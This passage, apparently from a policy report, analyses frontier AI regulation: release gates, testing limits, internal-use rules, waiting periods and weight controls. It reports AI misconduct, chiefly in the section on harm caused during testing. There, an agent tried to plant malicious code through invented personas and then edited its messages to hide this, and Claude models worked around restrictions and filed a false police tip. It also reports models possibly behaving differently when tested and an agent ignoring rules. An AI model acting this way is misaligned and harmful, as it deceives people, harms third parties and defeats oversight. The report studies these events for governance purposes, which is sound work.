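The June shutdown also showed that Anthropic could withdraw two hosted models from every customer in the world at once and begin restoring access the day after the controls ended. Such control is unusual among dangerous technologies. Engineers can also make smaller corrections, such as updating a classifier after somebody finds a jailbreak, and the new version applies to every later request.

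A government that has handed out weapons can rarely do this. In the 1980s the CIA supplied Afghan fighters with Stingers, which are shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. In the 1990s it offered large sums to buy them back but failed to recover them all. Some modern weapons depend on the seller for software and spare parts, which gives the seller leverage over the buyer, but the weapons usually keep working for a while without them.

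A developer can partly reverse a mistake with a hosted model by withdrawing it, so testing requirements for hosted release can reasonably be lighter, with a small release and close monitoring replacing some of the tests. An open-weight release is permanent, so it deserves more testing than a hosted release of an equally capable model. Even with a hosted model, withdrawal can't undo all harm. If the model has already found a flaw in a bank's software and told a customer how to exploit it, the customer still has the explanation after the model is withdrawn.

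### Bills that would let someone say no

Opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have required developers to give the government access 45 days before a release. The bill would have given testers 50% more time than the June order and made access compulsory. Access alone would not let the government stop a release, but three other proposals would create that power.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what ground | Progress |
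|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar) | The government, though the company could challenge it in federal court | Officials judge the model unsafe | Talks stalled in late September |
| FRONTIER Act (House) | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | An imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in June; 11 co-sponsors from both parties by November |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, from one of three listed causes | In circulation among lawmakers since October |

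*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Senate negotiators also wanted a duty of care requiring companies to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The negotiators had published no text and disagreed over who should run the tests. By 29 September it was unclear whether they could introduce anything before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, the emergency order could suspend a model's development or internal use as well as its release, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

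Under the Senate draft, the government could block a model first and the company would have to sue to reverse the decision, so the model would probably stay off the market during the case. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a judge in Washington, and the model would stay available until it did. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* says that private evaluators, registered with the department and paid by the companies, would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. No other federal agency could halt a model on its own.

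Anthropic has an obvious interest in making the government go through a judge to block a model, because an administrative order had just switched off its best models. There is also a good argument for involving a judge, since the government had been fighting the company on other matters and could use a power to block models as punishment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who found the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

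The harder problem with Anthropic's draft is the word "imminent". A test before release can show that a model takes over a simulated network in three of ten attempts, but not that anyone is about to use the model to kill 50 people. Mythos Preview would probably not have met the "imminent" standard in April, when Anthropic itself thought it too dangerous to sell. The draft, and to some extent the FRONTIER Act, are better suited to emergencies than to routine decisions about whether a new model should go on sale.

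Democrats take over Congress in January. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told reporters he hoped both parties could then agree on catastrophic risk (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). Any bill would still need Trump's signature, and CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that might slow the industry.

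### Britain's voluntary tests

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, judges that AISI has more staff and equipment than CAISI. Developers have let AISI test many models before launch, though it has no legal right to access them.

In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to AISI before release, although comparable American organisations had received it. It was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute in this way. Anthropic gave no explanation. The Next Web reported that British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American companies, and Brundage called the decision a "worrying precedent". Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that governments should make independent testing compulsory.

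The British government replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before, so this may turn out to be an isolated decision. But Britain would find a compulsory test awkward to enforce. Parliament could ban the sale of untested models in the United Kingdom, but an American company could respond by not selling there. The European Union has a much larger market and stronger powers, yet ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos 5 only after months of talks and did not have access to 5.1.

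### What a test cannot show

Testers can show that a model is capable of a dangerous task by getting it to complete the task, but a failure shows only that the model did not succeed with their instructions and tools in the time they had. Capability evaluations therefore give a lower bound on a model's ability and much weaker evidence about its upper limit.

Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of completing a simulated attack on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Testers who try ten times have about a 60 percent chance (0.95^10) of seeing no success, while an attacker who tries a hundred times has a more than 99 percent chance (1 − 0.95^100) of succeeding at least once. The testers could well report that the model cannot do a task that the attacker would almost certainly complete. More test attempts reduce this risk, but a long task can be expensive to repeat, and better instructions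 might raise the success rate above 5 percent.

Test results also go out of date. AISI's April result for Mythos was a poor guide to the product a month later. The May scores came from a newer version, so they don't show that the April test missed anything.

Some behaviour takes longer to appear than a test lasts. Anthropic added a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's alignment before staff could use it widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the company saw the most worrying behaviour only afterwards, while monitoring that internal use. Long tasks on a live network are hard to reproduce in a day. The institute concludes that testing before deployment is necessary but cannot be the main means of control.

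Models can also detect when they are being tested. AISI checked whether two Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, would sabotage safety research. Neither did so unprompted, but AISI could not rule out that they behaved differently because they detected the evaluation. This is a bigger problem when testing for bad tendencies than for abilities, because a model can hide a bad tendency just by behaving well during the test. Hiding an ability requires failing on purpose at something the model can do, and testers can look for signs of that.

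### When the test does the damage

In July 2026 AISI was comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them, 122 runs in all. The testers had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers and turned on internet access, as was common practice, to measure what a capable attacker could achieve. On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

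AISI's *Incident Report* states that an agent acted against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs, and nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintain the project, invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. It also left notes offering to cooperate with other agents, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

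The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, though the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The test was partly to blame. In several runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, and nobody had told it to leave real people alone. But other agents did the same when they had everything they needed. AISI could not say to what extent the agent believed the scenario was fictional.

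The institute later replayed the scenario and reported the results in October. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though its answers to separate questions often described such an attack as harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their output also mentioned more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would persist outside a test.

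In September Anthropic reviewed four cases in which Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same partner. On 9 October the company disclosed more cases, from evaluations and from its own staff's use, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most of these cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

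Testing a model without internet access is safer but less realistic, so it will probably miss some abilities that an attacker could use. AISI is trying to keep most of the realism by controlling which sites an agent can reach and monitoring runs live. A law that applies only at release does not address harm that a model causes during testing.

### Drug approval and nuclear test bans

The usual precedent for letting a regulator block a release is drug approval. A drug's maker has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective, and cannot sell it until the agency approves.

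Dean Ball, co-author of the proposal for entity-based regulation, objects to the comparison with drug approval because a frontier model has no fixed set of uses. A company asks the FDA to approve a drug for a particular condition at a particular dose, and a trial can measure whether patients with that condition do better. People use a frontier model for tasks as varied as drafting contracts, planning holidays and debugging software, and no trial could cover them all. An agency that had to certify a model as safe in general would either test a tiny sample of its uses or never finish.

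The objection is weaker against a gate that covers a few named dangers. Testers can find out whether a model can take over a network without knowing whether it gives good legal advice. The June order takes this approach, but only for cyberattacks. Drug approval is also somewhat less narrow than the comparison suggests, since American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions. But a gate limited to named dangers will miss others. AISI was measuring hacking when an agent started inventing people, and AISI had not expected such severe deception.

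Review time is another difficulty. The FDA aims to review an ordinary new drug in about ten months, after years of trials. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to its partners in April, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September. A ten-month review of Mythos Preview that began in April would have ended the following February, after both newer versions were out. Even if a regulator reviewed only the differences between versions, it would still need to repeat the dangerous-capability tests each time, because small changes in training can have large effects.

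The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans nuclear test explosions, which works because generals distrust untested weapons. A similar ban on AI capability evaluations would be perverse, because companies routinely sell software with known faults. They would mostly keep releasing models but understand them less well.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a closer model for responding to the incidents of 2026. It let its members keep testing underground as long as no radioactive debris spread beyond their borders. AISI's new network controls have a similar purpose, though the institute adopted them on its own initiative.

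## Use inside the company before release

A rule that applies at public release doesn't cover a model that only its developer is using. According to TechTrenches, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, so a rule that applied at general release would have taken effect about four months after the company had the model. A company may also use a model internally, replace it with a better one and never release it, in which case the rule never applies.

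Internal use before release matters more for frontier AI than for most products because a company can use an unreleased model to develop the next one faster, which a drug company cannot do with an unapproved drug. The model can write code that trains its successor, generate practice problems for it, grade its answers and run experiments that help settle its design. Using one model becomes part of training the next, so the stages form a loop.

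Suppose a company finishes model A in January and plans to sell it in April. From January, its staff run thousands of copies of A to help with the company's research, and they finish model B in March. When officials examine A in April, staff are already using B to develop model C. If the officials refuse the release, the company loses sales, but it can keep using B, and the chips that would have served A's customers are free for more research. A strict release rule could therefore slightly speed up AI-assisted research inside the company, at least until the lost revenue starts to limit it.

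### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and records of spending on AI agents. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the analysis.

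METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. The main measurement used Anthropic's capability index, the one that Kaplan compared with pretraining loss. Scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The result depends a good deal on method, since other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

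Outsiders who looked only at released models would have seen a smaller speed-up. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR said its own figure was higher because it included models not yet on sale, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these unreleased models had finished training between July and October.

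The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to add training compute faster. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. If that means 80 percent of the extra speed, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. People still directed most of the work, with AI assisting them. In informal polls, employees using the strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally.

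Even the twofold figure may be too high. The index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. METR also saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

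Readers cannot settle these doubts themselves, because Anthropic used its right to remove confidential material from the public version to take out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. In METR's favour, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

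A company's public account can differ from what it knows privately without being false. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a large gain in research speed, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold gain and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a gain of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

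Other developers' figures are hard to compare with these, so a regulator could not use them to tell which company's AI was speeding up its development most. Anthropic estimated in September, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26 percent of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) instead estimated that the company's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents did much better at monitoring training runs than at writing the code that serves models. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code.

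### Does the AI Act reach an unreleased model?

Unlike the three American state laws, the EU's AI Act has no duty specific to internal use, and it is unclear whether its general duties apply before release.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to a provider that places a model on the EU market. Article 3 defines this as first supplying the model for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, and a company whose staff use its own model has not supplied it to anybody. The Act also covers "putting into service", which includes a company's own use, but only of AI systems, not models. An internal coding agent is a system, so its developer may have put it into service. Even then, the heavier duties for systems mostly concern listed uses such as hiring, and writing training code is not listed.

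The Act also excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Using a model to build its successor is ordinary research and development, so an exemption that lawmakers presumably wrote to spare laboratories paperwork also fits the internal use that worries safety researchers most.

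The argument for coverage comes from recital 97 in the Act's preamble. It exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code behind a company's chatbot is arguably essential to that chatbot. The recital adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Under settled EU case law, however, a recital can help interpret the articles but cannot create a duty that they lack. Recital 97 would therefore be a weak basis for acting against a company in San Francisco that had supplied nothing in Europe.

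The Act probably covers some models used only inside the company. The Commission treats a developer's later changes to a marketed model as part of the same model, so the duties should apply to an improved version even if only staff can use it. For a model from a new pretraining run, the Commission may learn from the compute notice that it exists, but the duties to evaluate it and reduce its risks most likely don't apply until the provider markets it. The EU could close most of this gap by extending "putting into service" to models with systemic risk.

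### A finished weapon in a store

Current AI laws cover training and release but mostly skip the time in between. Weapons law covers the equivalent stage. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans member states from stockpiling or retaining chemical weapons, so a finished shell in a depot breaks the treaty even if no one ever fires it or transfers it to another country. An inspector does not have to show that anyone is still developing weapons. A matching rule for AI would apply once usable weights exist.

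A complete ban on possession would make no sense for a model that the company may lawfully sell a few months later, so the Convention's exceptions are a more useful precedent. A member country may hold up to one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals for research, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and must declare the facilities that produce them. Similarly, a law could let a company keep and test a new model while forbidding other uses.

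An unreleased AI model can help build the next model. Stockpiling bans never had to address this problem, because a stored shell doesn't help make another. Nuclear fuel is a closer comparison, because burning uranium in a reactor produces plutonium, which a country can extract and use in new fuel or in a bomb. A country that buys American reactor fuel therefore generally needs US consent before it extracts plutonium from the spent fuel, so the conditions on the original sale also cover what the buyer makes with it. An equivalent AI rule would attach conditions to any model that an unreleased model had helped build.

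### Tests, waits, reports and locked doors

A test before first internal use would move the release check to an earlier stage. Anthropic did a small version of this with its 24-hour alignment review of Mythos Preview. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposed requiring companies to assess risk each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. He also proposed letting the government block an internal use that presented an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process. Lifland supports this power but doubts that any process could avoid contested judgement calls, because so little is known about how to measure these risks.

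A rule on internal use needs a precise trigger. Engineers save many versions of a model during training, and these can already do useful work. If the rule applies only once training ends, a company can use a nearly finished version for weeks beforehand. A better trigger might be the first time anyone outside the training and testing teams can give the model a task on company systems, because access controls should record when that happens.

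It is also unclear who would judge the assessment. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz fears that a company could easily game a compulsory risk report. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework for California's law and keeps a separate policy for its own decisions.

#### The 14-day wait

On 30 November Anthropic adopted a waiting period. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Alignment and security work are exempt. Amodei described this as an experiment and said the period might get longer. He suggested that the whole industry face a compulsory wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

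A wait costs less time than its length suggests, because researchers continue with the previous model. Suppose that the old model lets them work at twice the speed of unaided people and the new one at 2.5 times. During a wait of 14 days they do as much as they would have done in 11.2 days with the new model, and so lose 2.8 days:

14 × (1 − 2/2.5) = 2.8 days

A wait of 60 to 90 days would set them back 12 to 18 days. If the new model were five times as useful as the old one, even the short wait would set them back about 11 days. The rule therefore has the most effect when capabilities jump, which is also when testers most need the time.

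Lifland's group modelled the effects of such waits over many generations of models. With a 14-day wait throughout, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The longer wait would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians from wide distributions, and the group assumed that the longer wait started in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could advance in steps too small to trigger the wait.

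Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer grossly inadequate. He generously assumes that humanity has six more generations of Claude before it loses control, and that all progress stops during each wait. Even then, the policy would delay the loss of control by 84 days. He also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait without guarantees that its competitors will do the same.

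The exemption for safety work may be the weakest part of the design. TechTrenches notes that the company itself decides which work counts as capabilities research, and some work is both safety and capabilities research. For example, an agent that repairs a reinforcement learning environment so that it no longer rewards cheating makes the next model safer and probably more capable.

#### Reports to government

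Reporting duties would interfere least with the work. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* says that Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, wants companies to report to the government how much of the development loop they have automated. METR's investigation suggests that a useful report would include scores for unreleased models, spending on agents, and the company's own estimate of the speed-up with its uncertainty. McCandlish's reason for the redactions, that publication would help competitors, does not apply to a confidential report. The government would still have to keep the report secret and employ people who could understand it.

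#### Limits on internal agents

Governments could also restrict what an agent may access or change, whichever model is running it. A company could let agents propose changes to training code but require a person to approve them, keep agents away from the weights and the monitoring software, and cap the computing an agent may use without permission. Software can enforce such limits, whereas an agent can disobey a written instruction. TechTrenches gives a first-hand account of a coding agent that twice sent code to a shared server although its rules forbade this in capital letters.

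Limits on internal use depend on sound internal systems. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems while its pretraining run was on hold, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Human approval takes fairly little staff time while people direct most of the research, but once agents produce more changes than staff can read, a company will be tempted to approve them unread.

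### Banning recursive self-improvement

Some members of Congress want to outlaw AI that improves itself. Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026) describes a planned bill from Representative Ro Khanna that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has a similar provision, and its forbidden precursor traits include substantially accelerating AI research and self-improvement without human help, according to Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* (2026). The bill would also pause the training and modification of any system above 10^25 operations until a new federal department had its staff and rules in place. An internal model could still design a successor during the pause, but nobody could train it. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence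 ban* (2026) reports that both versions of the bill are in committee.

The usual objection to a ban on self-improvement is that nobody can enforce it until somebody defines self-improvement. Lorica's example of a coding agent that improves a training pipeline is awkward for a ban because companies do this every day. Amodei also thinks of self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters data. At the other, a future model might build its successor, which would build the next one, without any human intervention or understanding. He calls this "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and thinks it may be possible soon. The table applies his proposed wait and a ban on full RSI to some cases along the spectrum.

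| Case | Wait of 60 to 90 days | Ban on full self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer uses last year's model to fix a bug in data-filtering code | Allowed | Allowed |
| A much stronger new model rewrites part of the training pipeline, and an engineer approves the change | Forbidden until the wait ends | Allowed |
| The new model writes practice problems for its successor | Forbidden until the wait ends | Allowed |
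| The new model repairs a training environment that rewards cheating | Unclear, because this is safety work that also improves training | Allowed |
| Agents design and launch the successor's training run, and a manager signs a form | Forbidden until the wait ends | Unclear |

A ban on only the most extreme internal uses is the easiest to defend, but it would change almost nothing today, and a company could evade it by having a manager sign a form. A ban based on the trait in the superintelligence bill would cover models that substantially accelerate AI research. If METR is right about Anthropic, such models already exist and the ban would apply to them from its first day, which Sanders and Casar may intend.

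Lawmakers could instead forbid a measured effect, such as progress at more than twice the historical rate. METR had better access than most regulators are likely to get, and its estimate still ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. A company near the limit could nearly always find a defensible analysis that put it below.

To enforce a waiting period, an official needs to know when the company finished the model and what staff then used it for. Computer logs can help with both, and the official doesn't have to judge how autonomous the AI was. The remaining dispute over definitions is where to draw the boundary between capabilities and safety work. Westover and Sheffield would accept a similar boundary that restricts some harmless work. The same approach would suit a waiting period, since an overbroad rule does much less damage if it lasts 60 days than if it is permanent.

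Supporters of a ban can also reply that laws often work without an exact definition. Congress has never defined insider trading, and American courts developed the offence case by case from a general ban on fraud. That approach is harder to copy here, because the superintelligence bill would expose individuals to up to 20 years in prison, and courts can strike down a criminal law too vague for people to know what it forbids. An agency could start with civil penalties and a published list of examples like those in the table. Companies could then ask the agency about doubtful cases before acting, much as taxpayers ask the Internal Revenue Service for a ruling on an unusual transaction.

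## Transfer of model weights

Limits on internal use work only while the developer controls every copy of the weights. Anyone else with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters, train it further and pass it on. The table lists five ways a capability can reach another organisation. These ways overlap. For example, weights that a foreign spy steals have also left the country.

| Route | What a law could attach to | Who would notice | Can anyone undo it? |
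|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed copy | The contract and the recipient's security | Both parties, and a regulator if they must report it | Partly, if the recipient honestly deletes its copies |
| Open-weight release | The decision to publish | Everyone | No |
| Theft | The developer's security beforehand, the thief afterwards | Perhaps nobody for months | Hardly ever |
| Export | The destination or the foreign recipient | The exporter, but no customs officer if the file travels online | Only if the recipient cooperates |
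| Distillation | The copier's contract, its false accounts or the chips it trains on | The developer, if it spots unusual questions | The developer can close the accounts, but the copier keeps its model |

Developers routinely license copies of their model weights to other organizations. Cloud companies such as Amazon run other developers' models on their own servers, and a government may want a copy on a network with no outside connection. The contract can limit which staff may access the weights and require the customer to delete them when it ends. These terms work with a few careful recipients, but LLaMA's weights leaked online after Meta shared them with every researcher whose application it accepted.

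Theft of model weights is hard to notice because the thief copies them and leaves the original in place. A developer has to detect the copying, usually from unusual traffic on its network, and the law does not always require it to report the theft. California's reporting duty covers stolen weights only if someone is killed or injured, a condition that the EU's code does not impose.

### Distillation

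In distillation, a copier trains its own model on a large number of the original model's answers, so the original weights never leave the developer. The new model picks up much of the original's skill in the areas the questions covered, but it may not pick up the safeguards. Two committee chairmen raised this concern when they opened an inquiry into Chinese AI, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*.

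Those chairmen lead the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Their joint report cites federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American models. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have all reported distillation in breach of their terms, according to *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. It is harder to say how much of China's progress depends on distillation. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would be about twice as far behind without American models and methods to learn from, but that estimate includes what they learn from published research.

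The law does little to prevent distillation. Rules on exporting weights don't cover it, because the copier collects only the model's answers, which the developer sells to millions of people. A developer can sue for breach of contract, but this is of little use against a company abroad that signed up under false names. The developer's own defences are probably more effective. It can look for groups of accounts that ask thousands of similar questions, and it can withhold the model's written reasoning, which is especially good training material. Neither measure will stop a copier who spreads the questions across many accounts over a long period.

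### What open-weight release ends, and what it gives

Monitoring, customer screening and withdrawal all depend on requests passing through the developer's servers. Once the developer publishes the weights, users can run the model on other computers, and the developer loses all three controls. The developer can still issue a corrected version, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that a correction helps only people who choose to install it. Labels on AI-generated text and images also become unreliable, because users can switch off the software that adds them.

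Refusal training is part of the weights, so it remains after download, but it is easy to remove. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo it, and an attacker can get the model to write those examples. Some developers try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, but researchers have broken leading methods by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Customers who fine-tune on harmless data can also weaken the safeguards by accident. The House committees estimated that removing the safeguards from the strongest recent Chinese model would cost a few thousand dollars of computing.

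Only one person has to remove a model's safeguards, because that person can publish the result. Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 113,000 derivatives on the sharing platform Hugging Face, according to the American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate*. Most are presumably harmless, but Alibaba could not recall them.

Some research on how models work requires direct access to the weights, and researchers who have them can repeat an experiment years later even if the company has retired the model. They also don't need the company's cooperation. Anthropic could withhold Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute before its release, but the institute can test Qwen's open-weight models without anyone's permission.

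Customers gain privacy. For example, a hospital can run a downloaded model in its own building without sending patient records to anyone. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt a model themselves, and security teams can use one to look for flaws in systems they would never connect to an outside service. Competition also lowers prices. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through online services.

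The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed the practical benefit of not depending on a few suppliers, because a firm running a downloaded model would have kept working. Nobody can switch off open weights, which makes them dangerous but is also why some customers want them.

For the great majority of models, the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the loss of the ability to recall them. Developers do not need to be able to recall a small model that summarises documents, for example. The trade-off becomes doubtful for the few open models that approach the frontier in skills such as hacking, where the benefits are much the same but a mistake does far more harm.

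### Decisions that move to before release

The November 2026 framework attempts to set rules for those few models. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote it with Z.AI, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu. It starts from the fact that a company can release a closed model's weights later but can never take them back. An open-weight developer therefore has to settle before launch whatever a developer hosting its own model would leave until afterward.

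The developer's first decision is what to leave out of the pretraining data. Refusal training leaves dangerous skills in the model for an attacker to uncover, whereas a model never trained on the dangerous material lacks them. Recent studies found that models trained on filtered data resisted malicious retraining far better than models given safeguards afterwards, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. However, a user can still paste the missing information into a question. Filtering also probably suits biology better than hacking, because hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, which no developer will want to remove.

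Open models also need different tests from hosted ones. Tests of a hosted model should focus mainly on what a customer can get out of the finished product. For an open model, the developer should first retrain it for harm and edit its weights, as an attacker would, then measure the result and compare it with what people can already get elsewhere. If an equally capable model is already free to download, one more adds little risk. The weakness of this comparison is that risk can build up over time, because ten releases in a row could each pass by being only slightly more dangerous than the one before. To address this, the framework suggests reviewing the cumulative trend from time to time, but it doesn't specify how large a rise should stop a release.

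The framework also calls for a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for hosted ones, whose developers can accept somewhat more risk because monitoring will catch some of the misuse. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers may publish the weights of green models, but should offer yellow ones only in stages, to vetted users or through a hosted service, and should hold back red ones. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the only remedies left are outside the developer's control, such as patching the software that the model can attack.

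Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had already tried staged release with its GLM-5.3 model in August. Vetted security partners examined it first, then customers got hosted access, and then the company published the weights. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own at about the level of Claude Mythos Preview. If that was GLM-5.3, as the dates suggest, the staged release gave defenders a few weeks before the capability could no longer be withdrawn.

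The framework is voluntary, and a company that profits from publishing weights decides which zone its own model belongs in. It also leaves out the risk of losing control of a model, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this worse. That seems too quick, because a developer can't withdraw a model once its weights are public, and withdrawal is one of the few remedies when a model behaves badly in a way the tests missed.

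According to Tech Brew, insiders said that the unpublished White House framework for testing cyber capabilities before release covers only closed models. One likely reason is that reviewing an open model's safeguards achieves little if anyone can remove them. But officials could still test what an open model can do without safeguards, and the results would be most useful for these models because nobody can reverse their release.

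### Export control on weights

The United States has tried once to control the export of model weights as a category. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it dealt with chips, but it also added item 4E091 to the export-control list, covering the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. BIS wanted to reduce the risks of "unchecked proliferation" of the most advanced models, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

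A company would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with an exception for 18 allies and for companies headquartered in those countries or the United States. According to Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025), the rule also covered certain weights trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology or equipment.

The framework exempted open weights, as American export law generally does with published information. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even above 10^26 operations, since there is little point in licensing the export of a model when a better one is free. But this meant that a developer in any country, including China, could have removed the controls on several American models by publishing a stronger one.

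The trigger would also have missed some of the strongest models. Kumar and Manning cite an estimate that only about two publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations as of April 2025. Later models became much stronger without always needing more computing. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so it could have sent them abroad without a licence.

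No company ever had to comply with the licence requirements. They were due to apply from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration told its enforcement officials to ignore them and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Item 4E091 stayed on the list, unenforced, for another 18 months, until a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule removed the provision on weights trained abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

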